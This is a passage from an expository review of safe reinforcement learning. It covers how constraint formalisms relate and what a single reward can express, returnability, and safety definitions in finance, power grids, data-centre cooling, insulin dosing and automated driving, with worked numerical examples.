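Wachi and colleagues tried to relate the common forms of safety limit more generally. By their definition, one form can be "transformed" into another if, for every limit of the original form, some limit of the other form permits exactly the same policies. If the replacement permits only policies that the original limit also permits, they call it a conservative approximation. They state three theorems:

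- A limit on the average cost at each step, with a threshold that can change from step to step, covers limits on the average total cost and on average visits to unsafe states.
- The same per-step form, without discounting, is a conservative approximation of a joint chance constraint.
- An almost-sure limit on the cost at each step, again with a changing threshold, covers almost-sure budgets and almost-sure limits with a fixed threshold.

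The theorem about average total cost holds only in a looser sense than the definition suggests. Suppose a robot passes two doorways on every run and can take a risky shortcut at each. Each shortcut has a cost of 1, and the average total cost per run may be at most 1. A robot that always takes only the first shortcut meets this limit, and so does one that always takes only the second. Per-step limits that permit both robots must allow a cost of 1 at each doorway, so they also permit a robot that takes both shortcuts, at a total cost of 2. Redefining the cost at each doorway does not help, because each limit still applies to one choice regardless of the other.

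The proof avoids this problem by setting the threshold at each step to the average budget the policy has left. At the second doorway, the threshold is 0 for a robot that always took the first shortcut and 1 for a robot that never did. A designer could not set these thresholds in advance, because they depend on the policy they are used to judge.

The theorem about almost-sure budgets has a similar gap, but a designer can close it by adding the threshold to the state. The threshold here is the budget left in the current run, and once the state includes it, the rule "never spend more than remains" is the same for every policy and run. This does not work for average cost, because an average also depends on runs in which chance turned out differently, and the robot has no record of those.

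The theorem about chance constraints holds with fixed thresholds, because a designer can divide the permitted probability among the steps in advance. But it guarantees little, because even a limit too strict for any policy to meet counts as a conservative approximation. The definition of a conservative approximation does not consider how many good policies the translation excludes.

### What a single reward cannot rank

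If one reward could reproduce all these goals, ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies when a reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as the original goal.

Their first theorem concerns goals that combine several rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$ by some rule. If any single reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum does:

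$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a).$$

A limit on cost generally can't be translated into a single reward, such as a weighted sum of reward and cost. In Skalse and Abate's version of a constrained goal, policies that miss the limit rank by how far they miss it, and policies that meet it rank by reward. They prove that no single reward gives this ranking except in degenerate cases, where every policy meets the limit, no policy does better than just meeting it, or the constraint and the reward already rank policies in the same way.

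The robot whose cost limit let it take the risky action on at most 30% of its choices shows why. If it takes the risk with probability $p$, the constrained goal ranks policies higher as $p$ rises to 0.3 and lower after that. Any single reward gives the policy a value of the form $a + bp$, which is a straight line in $p$, so it cannot peak at 0.3.

The single reward fails even if a designer considers every policy that breaks the limit unacceptable and so does not need to rank those policies against one another. A reward that ranks $p = 0.3$ above $p = 0$ must rise with $p$, so it also ranks $p = 0.31$ above both.

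The result is much weaker if the reward only has to select the right policy. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. The designer gives 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. This helps little in practice, because the designer must already know the policy. It also does not work for the 30% policy, because whenever a mixture of two actions is optimal, each action alone is optimal too.

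Skalse and Abate chose the stricter test because learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex task. A program that stops early returns an imperfect policy, which may be dangerous if the reward ranks imperfect policies badly. This is a good reason to require more than the right optimum. But the stricter test covers all policies, including many that no learning program would ever produce, so a translation that fails it may still be usable in practice.

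### Risk aversion and the running total

The second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Economists often describe a cautious person with a concave function $f$, under which each additional unit of money adds less benefit than the one before. A cautious agent would maximise the average of $f(G)$ instead of the average of the return $G$. Skalse and Abate asked whether a different reward could make an agent equally cautious while it still maximised its average return.

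They prove that it cannot if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5. A run that receives a reward of 10 at the first step and 0 afterwards has a return of 10. A run that receives 5 at every step also has a return of 10, because $5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \cdots = 10$. A new reward that ranks runs in the same order must also give these two runs equal returns. If it replaces 10 with $b$ and leaves 0 unchanged, it must therefore replace 5 with $b/2$.

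The proof extends this argument to all the rewards in a problem. The only changes that preserve the order of runs are changing the unit and adding a constant to every return, and neither affects how the agent chooses between gambles. The exponential criterion, among others, therefore cannot be translated.

The phrase "every conceivable sequence" matters, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. If each state can be reached by only one path and the robot receives its reward at the end, the designer can replace the final reward $G$ with $f(G)$. This applies to a robot that commits to one of two routes at the start.

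Without discounting, a designer can create the same position in any task by adding the total earned so far, $Z_t$, to the state. The new reward at each step is

$$f(Z_t + r_t) - f(Z_t).$$

Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $f(G) - f(0)$. This does not contradict the theorem, because the new reward depends on the running total as well as the original state and action. The method does not cover variance, because the variance penalty for a given return depends on the policy's own average. Skalse and Abate stress that the theorems do not rule out learning such goals, since specialised algorithms exist for many of them.

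### No formalism covers the others

A designer could look for a more expressive language than rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. By its definition, one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

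Five of the formalisms each express a task that the other four cannot. They include LTL, reward machines (automata that change the reward as events occur) and limit-average reward (the long-run average per step). If a robot collides once and then continues forever as it would have without the collision, its limit-average reward is unchanged, but it has permanently broken the LTL rule "never collide".

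Some formalisms in the comparison can express everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no program can optimise these more expressive formalisms efficiently in general. They advise practitioners to choose a formalism for each task. Their comparison covers policies that choose actions from the current state alone in a fixed environment, so it does not show what a designer could achieve by adding a monitor or a running total to the state.

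### Being able to return

Some safety goals concern what the robot could do, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Unlike LTL, the related language computation tree logic can refer to possible continuations, so it can express many such goals.

For such goals, Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists in each known environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the goal does not really depend on the environment. For example, if a warehouse has a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot, a penalty for entering keeps the robot from getting trapped. In another warehouse, where the door opens from both sides, the same penalty needlessly keeps the robot out of a useful room.

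Skalse and Abate consider a separate reward for each environment unsatisfactory, because someone would have to list every state from which the robot can return. This objection is serious for an agent in an unknown building, but it matters less to an engineer who already has a model for computing a shield, since a program can produce the list from that model. They also sketch a method, which they did not implement, in which the agent learns to estimate how well it could get back from each state and uses that estimate in its reward.

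Moldovan and Abbeel had given returnability a precise form in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent explores with a policy $\pi_o$ until a recall at a random time $T$. It does not know the environment, but it has a belief $\beta$, which assigns a probability to each possible set of transition probabilities $P$. They call the exploration policy $\delta$-safe if a return policy $\pi_r$ exists such that

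$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\,\mathbb{P}(\text{the agent gets home from } s_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\,\big] \ge \delta.$$

A learning helicopter with $\delta = 0.98$ could land safely with at least 98% probability when its operator ended the flight.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that this kind of safety is a property of policies rather than of states or actions. Suppose each crossing of a weak bridge has a 10% chance of stranding the robot for good, and $\delta$ is 0.8. A policy that crosses twice is safe, because the robot still has an 81% chance of getting home, but one that crosses three times is unsafe, because the chance falls to 73%.

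They also warn against replacing the belief with a single average model. Suppose a door either always opens from the inside or never does, and the robot considers both equally likely. If the robot goes in, it has a 50% chance of being trapped forever. In the average model, however, each attempt to open the door has a 50% chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually.

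Knowing that a way back exists may not be enough. If it leads through one exit in half of the possible environments and another exit in the rest, the robot has to guess. The definition therefore requires one return policy for the whole belief, rather than a separate one for each possible environment.

### Returnability as a limit on an average

In a known environment, returnability translates into an ordinary limit on an average. The designer first solves an MDP whose only reward is 1 for reaching home. This gives $v(s)$, the best achievable chance of getting home from each state. If the recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, the condition on the exploration policy becomes

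$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (1-\gamma)\,v(s_t)\Big] \ge \delta,$$

which is a constrained MDP with a lower limit instead of an upper one.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that when the environment is uncertain, deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. They therefore use the average model, but subtract a correction wherever the belief about a transition is uncertain. A policy that meets the corrected condition can be found by solving only two standard optimisation problems. The condition is stricter than the original, so every policy that meets it is $\delta$-safe under the belief, but it may exclude other safe policies. In one of their grid examples, the method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

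If actions are deterministic, returnability can again be a property of states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses this for agents that learn which states are safe as they explore. The algorithm starts with the states from which one action leads back to a trusted set. It then adds the states from which one action leads to any of those, and so on, using only states it has classified as safe. Computing a shield involves repeating a similar step, but that step adds states with no way out instead of states with a way back.

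Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty of its height map, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
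|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than even the most cautious rover. Among the restricted rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. A rover held to the 0.98 requirement only in the uncorrected average model did as badly as the unrestricted one.

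## Which definitions suit finance, energy systems and medicine?

In finance, rewards and losses are both sums of money, so any measure of the return reflects the harm. In energy systems and medicine, the harm is a physical event, such as a transformer burning out or a patient's blood sugar falling dangerously low, and a designer can subtract it from a reward only after assigning it a numerical value. This difference largely explains why the three fields use different definitions of safety.

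| Field | Harm | Same unit as the reward? | Who sets the limit | Usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and banking | losses, at worst the failure of a bank | yes, for the owner | the investor, and for banks also a supervisor | variance or CVaR |
| Grids, cooling and process plants | damaged equipment, interrupted service | no, the reward is usually energy or money saved | engineers, operators and regulators | operational constraints |
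| Drug dosing | injury or death of a patient | no, unless a designer assigns points to it | clinicians and professional guidelines | a cap on each dose, with penalties for bad readings |

### Portfolios and the Sharpe ratio

In the portfolio problem that Markowitz studied, the investor chooses the share $w_i$ of the money to put into each asset. If $\mu$ lists the assets' expected returns and $\Sigma$ records how their returns vary and move together, the mean-variance objective becomes

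$$\max_w\; w^\top\mu - \beta\, w^\top\Sigma\, w.$$

Suppose two funds each have an expected return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns are uncorrelated. An investor who splits the money equally still expects 6%, but the standard deviation falls to about 14%. If the returns were perfectly correlated, it would stay at 20%.

The Sharpe ratio removes the need to choose $\beta$. It divides the expected return above a safe interest rate $r_f$ by the standard deviation:

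$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-r_f}{\sigma}.$$

With a safe rate of 2%, each fund has a ratio of 0.20 and the mixture has 0.28. However, the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the bet. An investor who borrows at the safe rate to double the investment doubles both the numerator and the denominator, but also doubles every loss. So although the ratio can rank funds, it doesn't limit how much an investor can lose.

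Like variance, the Sharpe ratio can understate risk when losses are rare. If a fund beats the safe rate by 1 percentage point in 99 months out of 100 and falls 30 points short in the other, its true monthly ratio is about 0.22. But a five-year record has a 55% chance of containing no bad month, in which case the measured standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite.

### What bank supervisors require

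Bank supervisors use a tail measure instead. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the international rules on bank capital, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. Each day, these banks must compute their expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) at the 97.5th percentile of losses, which is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

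The Committee does not let banks rely on calm periods to estimate expected shortfall. A bank has to find the 12 months, in a record that goes back at least to 2007, in which its current portfolio would have lost the most. Because some of today's risk factors may lack such a long history, the bank first uses a reduced set that does have one, then scales up the result:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, stress}} \times \max\left\{1,\; \frac{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{full, now}}}{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, now}}}\right\}.$$

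If the reduced set gives 40 million for the stress period and 10 million for the past year, and the full set gives 12 million for the past year, the expected shortfall is 40 × 12/10 = 48 million. The basic calculation covers losses over ten days, but banks must extend it for risks that take longer to sell or hedge, up to 120 days for some credit risks.

A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank that replays the stress period averages about six of its worst ten-day losses. These may overlap, so the estimate rests on very few independent events. For risk factors with too little data to model, the bank must replace the tail average with the loss from a stress scenario, or with the maximum possible loss if it cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts.

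Supervisors may set stricter standards than these. They also approve the models separately for each trading desk, and each desk must keep passing tests of its profits and losses, according to another chapter on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website. The rule requires a bank with a higher expected shortfall to hold more capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors, but it does not forbid any particular portfolio. The owners' return doesn't include the harm a failed bank does to its customers, which is a reason for someone other than the owners to set the percentile.

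### Hedging by a learned policy

A bank that sells an option promises a payment that depends on the future price of an underlying asset. It hedges by trading that asset so that the gains offset the payment. The hedging error is the difference that remains at the end. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) traces the use of learned policies for this task to Buehler and colleagues, who in 2019 included trading frictions and convex risk measures in the problem.

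*Learning to Hedge Swaptions* (2025) applies the idea to options on interest-rate swaps. In each round, the program simulates a batch of market histories, runs its current policy on them, estimates the CVaR of the hedging error, and adjusts the policy to reduce it.

The choice of measure can change which hedge is best. Suppose one strategy ends 10 above or 10 below the target, with equal probability. Another hits the target on 96% of runs and ends 40 below it on the rest. The second has the lower mean squared error, 64 against 100, but its average shortfall over the worst 5% of runs is 32, compared with 10 for the first. A bank worried about its reserves would prefer the first.

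*Deep kernel hedging* (2026) trained policies under both kinds of objective, with CVaR measured over the worst 5% of outcomes, in a simulated market whose volatility varies randomly. Its method had a better CVaR than the other learned methods and was best or nearly best on the other measures. Whether such results hold in real markets depends on how well the simulator reproduces extreme conditions. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* avoids relying on a simulator by training and testing on recorded S&P 500 option data, but those data include only crises that have already happened.

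Even in finance, some safety rules are not about returns. A trader may have to stay within a position limit at every moment, and a ban on trading ahead of a client's order restricts the sequence of trades. A profitable violation of either rule would improve both the average return and the CVaR. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) cites a 2025 design called "Tail-safe hedging" that combines a risk-sensitive learner with a safety filter based on control barrier functions.

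### Voltage limits and timing rules in power grids

Electrical equipment has physical limits, and staying within them on average is not enough. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) state in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that most constraints in power systems must hold at every instant. They usually treat power balance, equipment limits and storage capacity as hard constraints. Customer satisfaction with car charging is a soft constraint because the aim is to get close to a target.

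One voltage controller in their review uses a cost of the form

$$c_t = \sum_i \max\{\,|v_{i,t}-1|-0.05,\;0\,\},$$

where $v_{i,t}$ is the voltage at point $i$ as a fraction of its normal value. A deviation of up to 5% is free. A point that stays at 1.06 all day has an average cost of 0.01, and so does a point that reaches 1.15 for a tenth of the day and is normal otherwise. The second may damage equipment that would survive the first. The controller uses a Lagrange multiplier, so, as Su and colleagues note, it cannot guarantee even that the voltage stays within the band.

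Such compromises are common. Of the 22 studies the review lists on electric-vehicle charging and building energy, 12 use soft limits on accumulated cost and 10 use hard limits at each instant. These applications are relatively forgiving, so a brief deviation may be acceptable. Another reason for compromise is that a program can easily keep its own commands within bounds, but the resulting voltages depend on the nonlinear behaviour of the whole network.

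Grid operators also need rules about timing. Once started, a generator may have to run for a minimum time before shutting down, then stay off for a minimum time. Its current output doesn't show when it started, so the controller's state needs a timer, like the monitor for a temporal-logic rule. Most electric cars must reach a target charge by a set time, which is an "eventually" rule with a deadline. A charging controller may therefore need both a power limit at every step and a temporal rule for departure.

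In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration*, Selim, Zhao and colleagues combine two kinds of limit for restarting small local grids after a blackout. They set explicit limits on voltage and frequency, and a 5% budget for deviations from the proper sharing of power between units. In simulations on a standard 123-point test network, their controller stayed within the sharing budget under various loads.

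Su and colleagues advise against safe reinforcement learning for a grid's central dispatch, because it may occasionally break a limit and conventional optimisation gives stronger assurances. *Real-time optimal power flow method via safe deep reinforcement learning* (2025) illustrates this concern with a simulated agent that computes dispatch decisions quickly but satisfies security constraints only "as much as possible". Su and colleagues also rule out safe reinforcement learning for relay protection, which must isolate a fault within milliseconds and cannot depend on whether training included that fault.

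### Cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling is easier to test in the field because temperatures change slowly, but *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) points out that a bad policy can still overheat devices and interrupt important services. It concludes that the temperature limits must hold at all times in every episode, including during learning.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and Trane, describes live experiments at two sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the controller in this case can guarantee limits on its own settings but can only predict future sensor readings. The same distinction applies to grid voltages.

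In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a policy trained offline on historical records to control the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre. In a room with 11 units, the policy sets each unit's fan speed and valve opening, 22 values in total. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 20% almost halves its power consumption but also reduces cooling.

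Zhan and colleagues treat the temperature limit as a penalty in the reward. For a sensor in the aisle that supplies cold air, the penalty is proportional to

$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the safety threshold. It is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above. The policy therefore has a reason to keep its distance before it reaches the limit. As with any fixed penalty, the result depends on the weights, here those that the engineers gave to temperature and energy.

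In 2,000 hours of experiments, the system saved 14–21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operational constraint. This is good evidence that the weights suited that building, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If violations occurred at random at a constant rate of 13 a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of observing none in 2,000 hours. Because violations are unacceptable in production data centres, Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a separate testbed of 22 servers and one cooling unit.

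The best-known figure in this field, the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016, is less certain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. Su and colleagues describe Google's system as reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as such without a public primary source that confirms this. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds more generally that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

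In heavier industry, Su and colleagues describe DeepThermal, a program that adjusts combustion in four large coal-fired power plants in China. It learned from one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors. In tests of 1 to 1.5 hours at three load settings, it raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%, respectively. DeepThermal solves a constrained MDP with Lagrange multipliers, which the review classes as a soft method. A vessel that could burst above a certain pressure would need a separate safeguard, such as a filter on the controller's commands or a relief valve that works independently of the controller.

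### Insulin after heart surgery

Doctors give insulin after heart surgery because high blood sugar raises the risk of infection, kidney injury and death. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can disturb the heart's rhythm, damage the brain or kill. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a program called GLUCOSE to recommend an hourly insulin dose on the first day after surgery (*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*).

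They imposed one hard limit, a maximum of 10 units of insulin per hour. Only 2.29% of the doses in their main database were larger, and they left such cases to physicians. Blood sugar itself enters through the reward:

| Blood sugar $x$, in mg/dL | Reward for the hour |
|---|---|
| below 70 | −1 |
| 70 to 140 | rises steadily from −1 to 0.2 |
| 140 to 180 | 0.2 |
| 180 to 220 | falls steadily from 0.2 to −1 |
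| 220 or above | −1 |

An additional penalty of 0.001 times the square of the dose discourages large corrections. The scheme scores injury and successful treatment on a single scale, so five hours in the target range offset one hour below 70, before discounting and the dose penalty. It also scores a reading of 65 the same as a reading of 30, which is far more dangerous.

Desman and colleagues judged the program without letting it treat anyone. They trained it on records of 5,228 patients, tested it on 920 others from the same hospital, and then used 649 patients from a database covering many hospitals. To estimate how the policy $\pi$ would have performed, they fitted a value function to the recorded steps, repeatedly moving each estimate towards

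$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The reward $r$ and next state $s'$ come from the records, while $\pi(s')$ is the dose the program would have chosen next. This works only to the extent that clinicians gave similar patients doses close to the one the program would choose.

The program's estimated average return was 0.0 in the first test, against −1.29 for the treating clinicians. In the second, it was −0.63 against −1.02. The second comparison is fairer because Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and picked the one that did best in the first test.

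They also asked two endocrinologists to review the whole records of 20 patients, including later readings, and write down the doses they would have given. The program's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.9 units in the first group of ten patients and 1.90 in the second, while the doses the patients had actually received differed by 1.97 and 2.24. Two other specialists then rated the dosing plans for risk of hypoglycaemia without knowing who or what had produced them. The program's plans scored as well as or better than the clinicians' plans.

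About 7.6% of patients in the main database had at least one hypoglycaemic reading. A random sample of 20 would include one or two such patients on average and would have a one-in-five chance of including none, so the review provides little evidence of how the program handles hypoglycaemia. Desman and colleagues propose a silent deployment, in which the program makes recommendations that nobody follows, and then a clinical trial.

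Designers of artificial pancreases, which dose insulin automatically for people with diabetes, use similar combinations. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* limits the infusion rate to 0.09 units per minute and gives a reward of −10 whenever blood sugar leaves the range from 80 to 180. The limit is the highest rate recorded among six patients and applies regardless of body weight, so it protects a light patient less than a heavy one. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* pairs the learner with a limiter that uses a predictive model. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines guidance in advance with correction afterwards.

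As with cooling, a program can guarantee the insulin dose but can only predict its effect. A dose of ten units is within the GLUCOSE cap, but it could seriously harm a patient whose glucose reading is already down to 75.

### Is a low average harm enough for a patient?

A bank can offset a loss on one trade with a gain on another because it owns both, but a patient who suffers brain damage gains nothing from other patients' better readings. An average over patients doesn't show how the risk is distributed among them. Suppose a dosing policy causes hypoglycaemia in 5% of patients. The risk may be 5% for everyone, or it may be 1% for nine patients in ten and 41% for the rest. A 5% limit on the average allows both, even if a doctor could have identified the high-risk patients in advance.

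Demanding zero risk would be no better, since the only sure way to avoid hypoglycaemia caused by insulin is to give no insulin. High blood glucose also does harm, and nearly half the patients in the GLUCOSE databases had at least one reading above 180. Doctors accept some risk in most treatments if the patient who bears it can expect to benefit.

A more suitable requirement is a chance constraint for each kind of patient:

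$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\text{blood sugar falls below 70} \mid x\big] \le \xi \quad\text{for every patient description } x.$$

Designers can then use average return to choose among the policies that meet this limit. A hospital would still want a cap on each dose, in case the predictions are wrong, and perhaps a temporal rule such as "after a reading below 70, give no insulin until a later reading is above 70". The severity of an episode matters as well as its probability, so a limit on the average of the worst readings could supplement the limit on probability.

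The requirement is hard to test for small groups. Desman and colleagues found that patients of each sex, race and diabetic status spent the most time in the acceptable range when their actual doses matched the program's recommendations. This may be partly because clinicians' doses match the recommendations more often for patients who are easy to treat. Only 33 of the 6,148 patients in the main database had type 1 diabetes. Even if none of the 33 had a hypoglycaemic episode under the program's dosing, the data would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of almost 9% for such patients.

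## Which definitions suit vehicles, aircraft and robots?

Vehicles, aircraft and robots can cause physical harm, as power grids can, so designers usually limit what these machines do rather than how much their return varies. Many also operate under written rules that predate learning systems. A highway code, for example, forbids certain sequences of events, and an engineer can restate some of it in temporal logic. However, the main public evidence on driverless cars is a crash rate, which is an average.

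### From road law to a formula

German road law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. To turn this into a formula, someone has to put numbers on "far enough" and "suddenly". *SanDRA* (2025), which checks the driving decisions of a language model against such formulas, compares the distances the two cars need to stop:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2|a_{\min}|} - \frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2|a_{\text{obs,min}}|} + v\,t_d.$$

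Here $v$ and $v_{\text{obs}}$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the two $a$ terms are their hardest braking, and $t_d$ is the rear car's reaction time. If both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at 10 m/s², and the reaction time is half a second, the safe distance is 20.3 m. The rule is then

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{precedes} \to \text{safe distance}),$$

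where "precedes" means that the other car is directly ahead.

This version is unfair to a driver whom someone else cuts off. If a car swerves in 12 m ahead, the rear driver has broken the rule without doing anything. Maierhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, therefore suspend the rule for a short time after a cut-in. With a grace period of three seconds, a simplified version is

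$$\mathsf{G}\big((\text{precedes} \land \neg\,\mathsf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in}) \to \text{safe distance}\big),$$

where $\mathsf{O}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some time in the last three seconds". The first version was a limit on the current state, but this one needs a monitor with a timer. Three seconds is enough here if the other car keeps driving at 25 m/s, because gentle braking of about 0.6 m/s² restores the safe distance in that time. During the grace period the formula allows any gap at all, so a separate rule has to forbid a collision.

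Researchers have formalised a fair number of traffic rules in temporal logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) lists earlier formulas for safe distance, overtaking and right of way, some in LTL and some in signal temporal logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that formal traffic rules mostly use "always", while descriptions of dangerous situations mostly use "eventually" and "until". An "always" rule is easy to monitor if its requirement contains no open-ended "eventually".

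According to *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), people can apply traffic rules reliably because the rules depend on how roads and lanes connect rather than on exact measurements. The distance rule is harder to formalise because it depends on measurements that the law does not specify.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), starts from a distance instead of a legal text. It asks how much room the rear car needs so that it cannot hit the front car whatever the front car does, within stated limits. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula as

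$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. In the worst case it describes, the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ from the start. The proof needs to check only two moments, the beginning and the point where both cars have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of them. This holds as long as the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one.

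With the speeds, braking and reaction time from the German example and $a = 3$ m/s², the RSS distance is 25.5 m. If the designer assumes that the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², the distance rises to 69.4 m. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. The proof holds for both distances, so the safety of an actual car depends on whether the assumed braking is right for its tyres and the weather.

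*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that an RSS rule combines a condition to maintain with a "proper response" for when the condition fails, such as braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The rule is therefore a limit at every step with a built-in fallback. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. In the second case, both cars share the duty to avoid a crash.

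RSS guarantees that the automated car will not cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. If another driver cuts in recklessly and a collision follows, the automated car is not responsible under RSS. The warehouse owner in the earlier examples, by contrast, counted every collision as harm, whoever caused it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* also acknowledges that proper responses can be uncomfortable and use more fuel.

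Engineers can combine RSS with temporal logic by treating "the RSS distance holds" as a basic statement in a formula. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) does this for following another car, which requires a safe distance in front, and for cutting in, which requires one both in front and behind.

A regulator can also use a distance rule to decide which crashes a car must be able to avoid. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) discusses a draft European rule that required an automated car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if

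$$\text{TTC} \ge \frac{v_r-v_f}{2a}+\frac{\tau}{2}+\tau_{\text{reaction}}.$$

TTC is the time until the cars would collide at their current speeds, $a$ is the braking deceleration, and $\tau$ can be read as the time the brakes take to reach full force. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s², a $\tau$ of 0.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 m. In the draft, the TTC was measured once the other vehicle was more than 30 cm into the lane. The analysis's objection is that an automated car could notice the sideways movement much earlier and avoid all cut-in conflicts, including those the draft would have excused.

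### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Crash statistics measure only outcomes, not whether a vehicle obeyed rules or kept its distance. In this field's terms, a crash rate is an average cost per mile, and the limit is the crash rate of human drivers.

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for its human benchmark. That is about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the benchmark. These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the crash list so that others can repeat them.

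The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently checked an earlier period. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

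Both comparisons required difficult adjustments because companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while private drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it does not need mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. A language model classified the crashes from written reports and matched the structured records on crash type only 74% of the time. Jang's checks suggest that classification errors do not explain the single-vehicle result, but they leave more doubt about the turning crashes.

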